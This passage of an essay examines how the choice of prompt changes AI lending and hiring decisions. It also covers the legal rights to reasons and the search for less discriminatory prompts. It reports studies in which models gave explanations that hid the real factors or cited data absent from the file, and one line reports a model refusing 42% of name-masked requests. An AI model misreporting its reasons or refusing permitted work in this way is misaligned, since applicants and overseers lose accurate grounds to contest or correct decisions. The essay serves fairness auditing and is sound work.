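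Prompt multiplicity makes each step harder. Even if the rejection email mentions a model, Joan will probably assume it gives every CV one correct score and won't think to ask who wrote its instructions. Any reason she gets will come from a single prompt. To show an error, she needs a standard to compare the decision with, and two equally good prompts don't provide one. If the insurer reruns the same prompt, a steady model will return 64 again, while an unsteady one may return 67 by chance. Another prompt might get her an interview, but she would get it because she appealed, while equally borderline applicants who didn't appeal would get nothing.

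### One refusal and five prompts

Suppose a borrower, Ruth Coleman, earns $5,000 a month and would owe $2,150 a month in debt payments, including a new mortgage, which gives her a debt ratio of 43%. The lender refuses her and tells her that this ratio was decisive. It uses prompt A, one of five equally defensible prompts that present the same criteria in different orders and formats. An auditor runs Ruth's file through all five, then repeats the test with lower debts.

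| Prompt | Ratio of 43% | Main reason for refusal | Ratio of 40% | Ratio of 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | refuse | debt ratio | approve | approve |
| B | refuse | debt ratio | refuse | approve |
| C | refuse | small deposit | refuse | refuse |
| D | approve | none | approve | approve |
| E | approve | none | approve | approve |

The lender's reason is true under prompt A, because lowering the ratio to 40% is enough to change the decision. Under prompt C the main obstacle is her deposit, and under D and E there is no obstacle.

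Advice based on prompt A may therefore fail. Suppose the lender tells Ruth to lower her ratio to 40%, and she spends a year paying off her car. If the lender has switched to prompt B by then, it will refuse her again, and if it has switched to C, paying off even more debt won't help. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* cites evidence that the groups most affected by the choice of model are also most affected by updates, so advice may be least reliable for the people closest to succeeding.

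The lender could test its advice on every prompt in the defensible set before giving it. It would then tell Ruth to reach 36% and save a larger deposit. She would have to do more than prompt A requires, but the advice would still hold if the lender switched to any of the other four prompts.

The two approvals do not by themselves show that refusing Ruth was an error. If the lender's rules accept any ratio up to 45% and prompt A led the model to treat 43% as disqualifying, the refusal was an error, and would have been even if all five prompts had refused her. Without such a rule, the split shows that some of the prompts give the wrong answer about Ruth, but not which ones.

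The split does tell the lender to be less confident. Suppose each prompt is right about 80% of files, the prompts make mistakes independently, and the lender starts with even odds on whether Ruth should get the loan. One refusal makes the odds 4 to 1 that refusing is right. Three refusals and two approvals give

(0.8³ × 0.2²) / (0.2³ × 0.8²) = 4

which is again 4 to 1. Five refusals would have given 4⁵, or about 1,000 to 1. Real prompts for one model share many of their mistakes, so five refusals would prove much less than this, and prompts are probably less accurate on files that divide them. Still, the lender has much weaker grounds for refusing Ruth than for refusing somebody who fails under every prompt.

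Her case looks borderline, but repeated runs might show that the prompts' results differ only by chance. If prompt A instead refuses her every time and prompt D approves her every time, she may not be near the cut-off under either. The two prompts may give different weight to her debts and her steady job.

The split could also mean nothing. An advocate who tried fifty prompts and reported only five could make almost any file look disputed, and the two approvals don't count if testing shows that prompts D and E approve too many people who default. Here, the lender chose the five prompts in advance and tested them properly, so the split is a good reason to reconsider Ruth's application but not to reverse the refusal automatically.

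### Whether the stated reason made the difference

The auditor confirmed the lender's reason by changing Ruth's debt ratio and running prompt A again. Asking the model for its reasons is much less reliable. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that changed seven models' decisions but were missing from their stated reasons. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, religion or tone of writing, and compared the decisions and explanations.

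In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version, citing the debt ratio, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A single pair could differ by chance, because the researchers ran each version only once. But across 2,500 synthetic loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often, usually without citing tone.

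These models are no longer new, but the results show why a lender shouldn't copy a model's explanation into a refusal letter without testing it. An applicant could spend a year reducing her debts when a more formal letter would have changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues also cite research finding that language models can't reliably identify the smallest change that would alter their own answers, which is what a refused borrower wants to know.

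In their November 2026 audit of mortgage decisions, Agarwal and colleagues examined how stated reasons change with the neighbourhood and the prompt. They took 8,373 applications that real lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small open models judged each application twice, once unchanged and once with the neighbourhood data replaced by data from a mostly white area with similar income in the same city region. The applicant's finances stayed the same. They ran the test with four prompts: a basic one, one that required fair decisions under credit discrimination law, one that told the model to ignore the neighbourhood, and one that cast it as a fair-lending examiner.

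With the basic prompt, three of the models refused the original applications more often than the white-neighbourhood versions. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B and Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made nearly the same decisions about both versions but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it listed "other", which nobody can correct or dispute, as a reason in 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood versions.

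Some reasons had no basis in the file. None of the prompts included credit history, yet one model tuned for finance cited it for 52.6% of the refused applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and for 45.9% of the white-neighbourhood versions. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B did not cite credit history more often for either kind of neighbourhood. When told to ignore the neighbourhood, it cited credit history significantly more often for the original applications in 10 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

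Instructions to be fair also made models' use of the vaguest reason, "other", more unequal. With the basic prompt, models gave "other" significantly more often for the original applications in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. This rose to 35 with the prompt about discrimination law. A lender that added a sentence about fairness could therefore leave some applicants with less to contest.

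The audit doesn't report how often one applicant's decision changed between prompts, but a minimum can be worked out from its averages. For Llama 3.1 8B, telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood cut the average gap in refusal rates from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The refusal rates for the two versions must have moved by at least 6.4 points combined, so at least 3.2% of decisions changed on average. The true figure could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

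This is imperfect evidence of prompt multiplicity because the four prompts are not equally defensible. All of them included the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which a careful lender would leave out. The models also lacked credit scores and other information a real underwriter would have, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a chat format that most of the models were not trained on. The rates may be quite different for the stronger models a lender would probably use.

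### The right to reasons in American lending

American borrowers have a stronger right to reasons than most rejected job applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give refused applicants its reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has explained that the stated reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

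In 2022 the CFPB added that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. That guidance has not been in force since 12 May 2025, when a notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew it along with a 2023 circular on denial notices and dozens of other documents, though the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that the statute, Regulation B and its official interpretations did not change. The three later amendments to Regulation B listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, effective from 21 July 2026, do not concern denial notices. So lenders still have to give reasons, although the CFPB has said that it is reducing its enforcement.

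*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, reports that the CFPB issued newer guidance on the subject, "Circular 2026-03", in May 2026. The number and content closely match those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so this may be a mix-up, and a lender should find the official text before relying on the circular.

The right to reasons does not clearly cover the prompt. The official interpretations of Regulation B require a lender to name the factor that counted against an applicant, but not to explain how or why it did. Ruth's notice would probably comply, even though two equally good prompts would have led to approval. If the model had never received her credit history, a notice citing it would not describe a factor the lender actually considered.

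Other rules mostly concern the applicant's data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that if a report from another company contributed to a refusal, the lender must name that company. Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct it, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover those two activities. These rules would help Ruth if the lender had recorded her debts wrongly. They probably wouldn't help her learn about prompts D and E, because the prompts are not data about her.

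Federal bank supervision could fill part of the gap, since examiners can ask for documents that applicants can't. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has produced a framework for examining their use of AI. But the advocacy group Better Markets says the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of refusals without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

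### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask whether an automated decision took place and get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

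Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice made these rights more useful. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a loan after a credit agency gave the applicant a poor score. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A supplier that uses a prompt to score applicants therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to its customer.

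In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula doesn't meet that standard, but telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result may. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing rights.

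This ruling gives Ruth's European counterpart a good argument for learning the criteria in prompt A, and perhaps their order if it mattered, since they are part of the procedure the lender applied. It doesn't clearly entitle her to the text of the prompt, and it gives her little claim to learn about prompts the lender didn't use on her file. The court suggests varying the applicant's data, which would show her that a ratio of 40% would have been enough, but not that 43% would have been enough under prompt D. If the lender had run all five prompts and taken a vote, the disagreement between them would have been part of the procedure, and she could more plausibly ask about it.

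Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses, because it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a listed high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affected someone, that person has a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes recruitment and most credit scoring, but it doesn't obviously cover a bank's screen for customer complaints. An organisation might have to explain that a model scored the applicant against four criteria, but the article doesn't mention other prompts the organisation could have used. The article depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so its start date is as uncertain as theirs.

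Joan applied in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. For significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, organisations must give people information, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Joan could use these rights if the manager only glanced at the red group before rejecting it. However, the rights don't require the insurer to try another prompt.

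### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Some philosophers argue that people who want to contest a decision need a justification for it, not an account of how the algorithm worked. To contest a decision is to claim that it fails to meet the right standard. Knowing how the algorithm worked often doesn't settle whether it does, because a model may rely on a proxy for what matters and still reach the right decision. A justification states what is supposed to make the decision correct, so the person can challenge its facts or its reasoning. These philosophers accept that a model could invent a respectable justification for a biased decision, and they recommend checking regularly that the justifications in similar cases are consistent.

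This argument is persuasive for many appeals. If the lender counted a car loan that Ruth had already repaid, she can show the mistake without knowing anything about the prompt. Seeing the prompt alone also wouldn't help Joan much, because four sensible criteria don't look wrong in either order.

Opposite decisions can both have good justifications. The lender could refuse Ruth because a ratio of 43% leaves her little room for a rise in her bills, or approve her because her steady job makes 43% affordable. A bank officer or a language model could argue convincingly for either. If the lender applied prompt A to everyone in the same way, checking the justifications for consistency wouldn't reveal that another prompt might have changed Ruth's result. She can learn how much her result depended on the prompt only if somebody tries the other prompts and tells her the results.

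### Telling applicants about disagreement

The lender could add a sentence to its letter: "We tested your application with five sets of instructions that we consider equally good, and two of them would have approved it." Ruth would then know that an appeal was worth her time and that the refusal didn't have to mean she was a bad risk. An applicant refused under all five prompts would know to look for a factual mistake or improve her finances instead. Publishing the overall rate of disagreement would also give lenders a reason to reduce it.

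Gaming is a serious concern if the lender publishes its prompts, because applicants could tailor their applications to the wording. Disclosing only how many prompts disagreed reveals far less. That number might encourage Ruth to reapply with small changes until she succeeded, but the lender could allow one reconsideration on the same facts. An applicant who pays off debt because a letter recommended it is not gaming the system.

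Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, at least to disclosing a count. A supplier may have spent months testing a long prompt and can reasonably want to keep it from competitors, but a count such as "two of five" doesn't reveal the prompt. If a dispute depends on the wording, a regulator or court can read the prompt in confidence, as in the *Dun & Bradstreet* procedure.

A lender might also fear appeals from everyone near the cutoff. Suppose the results of 6% of 10,000 applicants depend on the prompt, and the lender refuses half of those 600. If all 300 appeal and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours, which a lender could probably manage. An employer with 100 posts and the same number of appeals has a harder problem, because most of the 300 would be appealing for places that don't exist, and each successful appeal would displace somebody else. The employer might do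 better to tell applicants beforehand how it will settle close cases.

The letter shouldn't describe two approvals from five prompts as a 40% chance of approval. Even if the lender had drawn the prompts at random, that result would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 5% to 85% across all the prompts it could have used. The lender should also fix the number of prompts in advance and report how many led to approval and how many to refusal, not just that they disagreed.

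If lenders had to disclose only the disagreement they had already measured, they would have a reason not to measure it. Any duty to disclose should therefore come with a duty to test. The case for both seems strong for high-stakes decisions, with individual notices where the organisation can act on an appeal and published overall disagreement rates where it can't.

### What a reviewer would need

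Whoever hears the appeal can't investigate the role of the prompt without records from the time of the decision. A reviewer would need:

- the application exactly as the model received it, including any text that software extracted from a PDF;
- the full prompt, the date the organisation adopted it, and its reasons for choosing it;
- the model's name and version, its settings, and any policy documents the system looked up;
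- the complete answer from every run, including any that the organisation discarded;
- the cut-off or ranking rule, and the number of places available;
- the other prompts it tested, how well each performed, and what each would have decided in this case;
- any changes a person made to the model's answer, and the notice the applicant received.

A reviewer who has the full prompt and the application can check whether the stated reason had any basis in the file. With records of every run, the reviewer can also separate the effect of the prompt from chance. The dates on which prompts were adopted show whether someone changed the prompt after seeing whom it selected.

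Existing duties cover part of this list. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep applications and other recorded information used to evaluate them for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision. This seems to cover the model's answer, but less clearly covers alternative prompts that the lender never ran on the file. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, though this duty is subject to the same uncertain timetable. Agarwal and colleagues report that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, introduced mandatory frameworks in December 2025 and April 2026 that require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

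Another reason to run alternative prompts early is that the supplier of a rented model may retire it before an appeal begins. Nobody could then find out what another prompt would have produced. Running the prompts at the time of the decision and saving the answers avoids this, though it means keeping more personal data. The saved answers may or may not help a human reviewer much, but without them the reviewer can do little more than form a new opinion of the application.

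## Searching for a less discriminatory prompt

Joan can rarely win by showing that another prompt would have got her an interview, but a group of applicants may do better. Suppose an employer's prompt rejects women more often than men, and another prompt would find equally good staff while narrowing that difference. US law has traditionally let the rejected women sue, even if nobody meant to exclude them. The other prompt is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the organisation's purpose as well as the current one but with a smaller gap between protected groups. The women need evidence that the two prompts are equally good, although such evidence weakened Joan's complaint that the insurer acted arbitrarily.

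### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral has a worse effect on one group. Claims about algorithms usually allege disparate impact, because it is hard to show that a model intended anything. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, set out the three steps that courts generally follow under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination:

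1. The applicant shows that a practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group, usually with statistics.
2. The employer can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as finding people who handle claims well.
3. The applicant can still win by proving that the employer could have met the same need, without undue hardship, through a practice with less disparate impact.

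The last step is very hard if the practice is a trained model. Cen and colleagues describe a claimant who tries to build a fairer version of an employer's screening tool. She can't afford the computing power, and the employer refuses to hand over its data or its model because they are trade secrets. The researchers propose a way to estimate, from as few as seven small models, whether a fairer large one exists.

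If an employer rents a model that anyone can rent, a claimant who challenges the employer's prompt can try other prompts on the model herself, without training anything. She still needs the employer's prompt and a good set of past applications with known results, because she has to show that her alternative picks equally good applicants.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, but applicants can still bring some claims themselves.

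In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the government's guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Office proposed a narrower test, under which an employer would only have to show that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that her alternative would be equally effective. The Office added that only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible relation to the job can create liability. Read literally, this would protect almost any sensible prompt, whatever the alternatives. For example, both orders of the insurer's four criteria have a plausible relation to handling claims,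 even though the choice between them was accidental.

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. They will probably get little help from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

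The change has gone further in credit, where a CFPB rule in force since 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. The CFPB had already stopped using the theory in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. A legal analysis on Mondaq warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender therefore still has good reason to look for a less discriminatory prompt. A disparate-impact claim over a car loan would depend on the law of the borrower's state or on a court that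 disagrees with the CFPB.

State and local rules now matter more, but they differ. New York City, for example, requires annual bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions.

The Supreme Court may soon change the law again. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which PRRAC (2026) describes as a case about a Maryland county's race-neutral admissions policies. The Court will decide what evidence people need to claim that a neutral policy is racially discriminatory. The ruling could also affect disparate-impact claims in employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

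### Who should do the searching?

Under the three steps, the claimant has to find the alternative. Emily Black and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that the firm should have to make a reasonable search itself. They reason from predictive multiplicity that if many equally accurate models have different gaps between groups, a firm can often reduce its gap without losing accuracy. The firm is also in the best position to search, because it controls model development and has the data. On this view, a firm that never looked for an alternative has little basis for claiming that its gap was necessary.

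Critics reply that such a search has no natural end, since one more model might always be fairer. The law is also unclear about how much a firm has to spend.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) are sympathetic to searching but raise the harder problem of how a court would recognise a real alternative. They prove that someone who already has the data can nearly always construct a rule that looks better than the firm's. For example, a rule could select exactly the good applicants in the old data and everybody in the new data. This rule would be useless, but it would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in selection rates between groups on the new data.

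A prompt can be fitted too closely to past cases in the same way. Someone with the insurer's records could keep adding small rules, such as a preference for people who have worked in a bakery, until the prompt got every old application right. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected, in future use, to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to judge what is reasonable, and it should be suspicious of a much more complicated alternative. Two prompts that list the same four criteria in different orders are equally simple, so that particular concern doesn't apply to them.

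Hindsight is also a problem. Suppose a firm tests two models, finds no difference between them and picks one. A year later, the records of real applicants show that the other model would have had a smaller gap. A claimant could present that model as the less discriminatory alternative, although the firm had no way of knowing. Laufer and colleagues think a court should use only the data available before deployment to judge whether the firm did wrong. The court has reason to use all the data when it decides what the firm should do next.

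The case for a duty to search seems stronger for prompts than for trained models, because testing prompts costs little. With a cheap model, testing 50 prompts instead of the ten suggested earlier would raise the cost from about $50 to about $250. The main expense is the time of someone qualified to check that each prompt matches the organisation's policy. An organisation can also try its prompts on several models. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing different model families as a cheap alternative or supplement to adjusting a single model.

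However, the duty is still a proposal. The CFPB used to encourage lenders to search for fairer models, but its new rule removes much of the legal pressure to do so.

### Ten applicants in two groups

The earlier example of ambiguity, with ten applicants, also illustrates what a search can determine. There are five posts, applicants A1 to A5 are qualified, and each of three prompts is 80% accurate. Suppose A1, A3, A6, A8 and A9 belong to group G and the others to group H.

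| Prompt | Selected from G | Selected from H | Gap in selection rates | Qualified people selected from G | Qualified people selected from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| P2 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| P3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 60 points | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

If these results held for a large number of applicants, an employer that used P3 would have trouble defending it. P1 and P2 are just as accurate and their gaps are a third as large, so either would be a less discriminatory alternative.

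With five posts, the employer can't reduce the gap below 20 points, because it can't select equal numbers from two groups of the same size. Even a perfect prompt, which selected A1 to A5, would take two people from G and three from H. If the employer needed only four people, it could close the gap with only one mistake by selecting A1, A3, A4 and A5. Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that when groups differ in how many members are qualified, perfect accuracy requires a gap, but accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only above a certain level of accuracy. Most real systems are well below that level, so a firm can seldom argue that its gap was mathematically unavoidable. That doesn't guarantee that anyone can find or build the fairer system.

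Ruling out P3 still leaves the employer with P1 and P2, and the choice between them changes the outcomes for A1, A2, A6 and A7, so ambiguity is still 40%. Pairwise disagreement rises from 26.7% to 40%, because P3 agreed with each of the other prompts more than they agreed with each other. A search for fairness between groups can leave individual decisions just as dependent on the prompt, or more so. A1 is rejected under P1 and selected under P2, but she can't use disparate impact to demand P2, because both prompts produce the same gap between groups.

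A different measure of fairness might break the tie. P1 selects half of the qualified people in G and all of those in H, a gap of 50 percentage points in favor of H. P2 selects all of the qualified people in G and two thirds of those in H, a gap of 33 points in favor of G. An employer that cares most about equal chances for qualified people could reasonably prefer P2. But it would need to know who is qualified, and it should choose the measure before it sees which applicants benefit.

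### The lowest gap is partly luck

Testing many prompts and keeping the one with the smallest gap creates a statistical trap. Suppose 50 prompts all have a true gap of 8 percentage points, and the employer measures each gap with an independent random error of 2 points (one standard deviation). The luckiest of 50 such errors is on average about 2.25 standard deviations below zero, so the best prompt will appear to have a gap of about

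8 − 2.25 × 2 = 3.5 points

The employer would think it had more than halved the gap, but new applicants would face the full 8 points. The error grows with the number of prompts tried. The best of ten prompts would appear to have a gap of 4.9 points, and the best of 1,000 a gap of 1.5.

Getting the error as low as 2 points takes roughly 1,000 applicants in each group if about 30% of applicants succeed. With 250 in each group, the error would be about 4 points, and the best of 50 equally bad prompts would appear to have closed the gap entirely.

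Real searches are less misleading than this example for two reasons. First, an employer normally tests every prompt on the same applicants, so much of the error is common to all the prompts and doesn't affect which one comes out best. If this shared error made up three quarters of the variance, the best of 50 prompts would appear to have a gap of about 5.8 points instead of 3.5. Second, the prompts' true gaps may differ. Suppose they vary around 8 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the independent error also has a standard deviation of 2. The best prompt would appear to have a gap of about 1.6 points, but its true gap would be about 4.8, so about half of its apparent improvement over the average prompt would be real.

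The standard precaution is held-out testing. The employer randomly divides its past applicants into two sets, searches for a prompt on one, and uses the other only to compare the winning prompt with the current one. Any advantage the winner had by chance on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. The employer also has to check accuracy on the second set, because a prompt that picks worse staff isn't an alternative in the legal sense. If the result is unsatisfactory, the employer needs a third set of applicants before it can search again.

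Laufer and colleagues tried this with ordinary prediction models. They trained many versions of each type of model by varying the random starting point or the sample of training data, picked the one with the smallest gap out of 100, and tested it on new data. On income data, the gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average for the models tried. The random forest model also became more useful, but the logistic regression model became less so. On a much smaller set of credit data, where the gap was already small, the search did not significantly reduce it.

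The chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new data between 30% and 73% of the time with the income data, but only about 1% of the time with the credit data, no better than choosing at random. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. The same should apply to an employer whose records show that it tried 50 prompts and, in hindsight, kept the wrong one, because employers would otherwise be safer not searching.

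### When to stop

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) address the objection that a search could go on forever. The firm first decides how large a reduction in the gap would justify the cost of trying one more model. It then draws models at random until it is confident that the next one would, on average, reduce the gap by less than that.

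The average gain from one more draw is the probability that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After t draws, with an accepted risk δ of being wrong, the probability of beating the best is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

This limit remains valid even if the firm checks the results after every draw. The improvement can't be larger than the best gap so far, since a gap can't fall below zero.

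For example, if δ is 5% and the best gap is 4 points, then after 50 draws the next draw has at most a 13.1% chance of improving on that gap. The average gain from the next draw is therefore at most 0.131 × 4 = 0.52 points. After 100 draws, the average gain is at most 0.30 points. A firm that had set its threshold at 0.3 points could stop there and show the calculation to a court. If the firm could also assume that very fair models are at least as rare as slightly less fair ones, the limit on the average gain would be half as large, and the firm could stop after about 43 draws.

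In tests on credit, employment and mortgage data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. These were conventional models, so the number of prompts worth testing could be quite different.

The rule applies to prompts only if they are drawn independently and at random from a fixed source. A recruiter who writes a prompt, looks at the result and then writes a better one is not drawing at random. An employer could instead list the options it considers defensible and let a computer combine them. For example, four criteria can appear in 24 orders, which with three formats and two job titles for the model makes 144 prompts. The guarantee would cover only those prompts, not what might happen if the employer dropped a criterion or changed the model.

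The rule also doesn't correct the winning prompt's measured gap, which still looks smaller than it is because of luck. Hays and colleagues allow for measurement error by assuming that this luck behaves in a regular way as the search continues. An employer that uses their rule should therefore test the winning prompt on held-out applicants.

### Do prompts change the gaps between groups?

A search is worthwhile only if some defensible prompts produce smaller gaps than others. The obvious candidate is a prompt that tells the model to be fair. An early study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), found that careful prompting significantly reduced differences in how a model treated demographic groups.

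Later results are less encouraging. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias failed in hiring once the prompt included realistic context. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling models to ignore a candidate's name and gender completely would reduce gender bias. They gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Without the instruction, the same résumé scored on average 0.16 points higher with a female name, on a scale from 1 to 10. With the instruction, the difference was an estimated 0.02 points smaller, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.306). They tested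 only one wording, and their margin of error allows for a moderate reduction of up to about 0.07 points. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the estimated difference was larger with the instruction.

Removing the names almost eliminated the difference, inevitably, because the male and female versions were then identical. It is still useful advice for employers, who decide what information to give the model. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which software had replaced the name with a privacy marker.

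Hiding names also wouldn't remove every sign of gender. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, which differed in names, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. In a follow-up experiment, typically masculine words raised the estimate even when the name stayed the same. The Japanese result went in the opposite direction, perhaps because that study measured suitability rather than salary. An employer that reduces a gap in one type of output could therefore miss or worsen a gap in another.

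Keita and colleagues also compared two roles for the model. One was a recruiter with 4 to 10 years' experience who often relies on intuition and has no training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior HR expert who uses standard methods and has had fairness training. The senior role significantly narrowed the salary gap in 7 of 15 comparisons and widened it in 2, by amounts between $250 and $1,004. When the models were told to consider the whole profile, as a real employer would want, only one of the five changes was significant. Most of the models were old, and some settings differed between the two roles, so part of the effect may have other causes. Still, an employer can't rely on a more impressive job title to make a model fairer.

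More recent models may have a smaller gap to correct. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five fairly recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, with three forms of answer. They changed only the applicant's name and planned 36 comparisons between groups. None of the differences was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, they used further data to rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places. The tests for lending and triage were less precise and could have missed effects two to four times that size.

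Rewording the instructions also made no detectable difference to the gap between Black and white applicants. The test initially showed an apparent reversal of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but this was because the two groups had different applications in that part of the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. An employer could easily make the same mistake by comparing prompts on different batches of applicants.

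These studies all changed signs of identity on otherwise matching applications. That is a good way to test whether a model treats people differently because of their apparent identity, but disparate impact concerns the selection rates of real applicants, who also differ in other ways. Suppose more of the insurer's female applicants have worked in call centres and more of its male applicants have studied mathematics. Moving customer experience to the top of the list could then raise the proportion of women selected, even if names had no effect on the model's output. Swapping names would show no difference under either prompt. The order of the criteria might matter more than any sentence about fairness, even though nobody chose it for its effect on men and women.

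An organisation should also check what else a fairer prompt changes. In the mortgage audit, telling models to be fair made them give vague reasons more unequally across groups, and rewriting complaints in a standard style reversed some gaps between groups.

### When a fairness instruction is itself discrimination

A prompt can reduce disparate impact by introducing disparate treatment, for example by favouring members of one group to even out the results. Employers generally can't do this under Title VII, which protects men as well as women, and white applicants as well as Black ones.

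| What the employer does | Does an applicant's group affect the result? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to ignore names and sex | Not if the model complies | Low |
| Tells the model to be fair to every group | Only a test can show | Uncertain |
| Tells the model to favour women in close cases | Yes | High |
| Chooses a neutral prompt because it had a smaller gap on past applications | Not directly, though group results influenced the choice | Probably low, but disputed |

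The instruction to favour women is the clearest problem. Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, sex and certain other characteristics. An instruction to add points for women would probably break that rule if the model's score counts as a test result.

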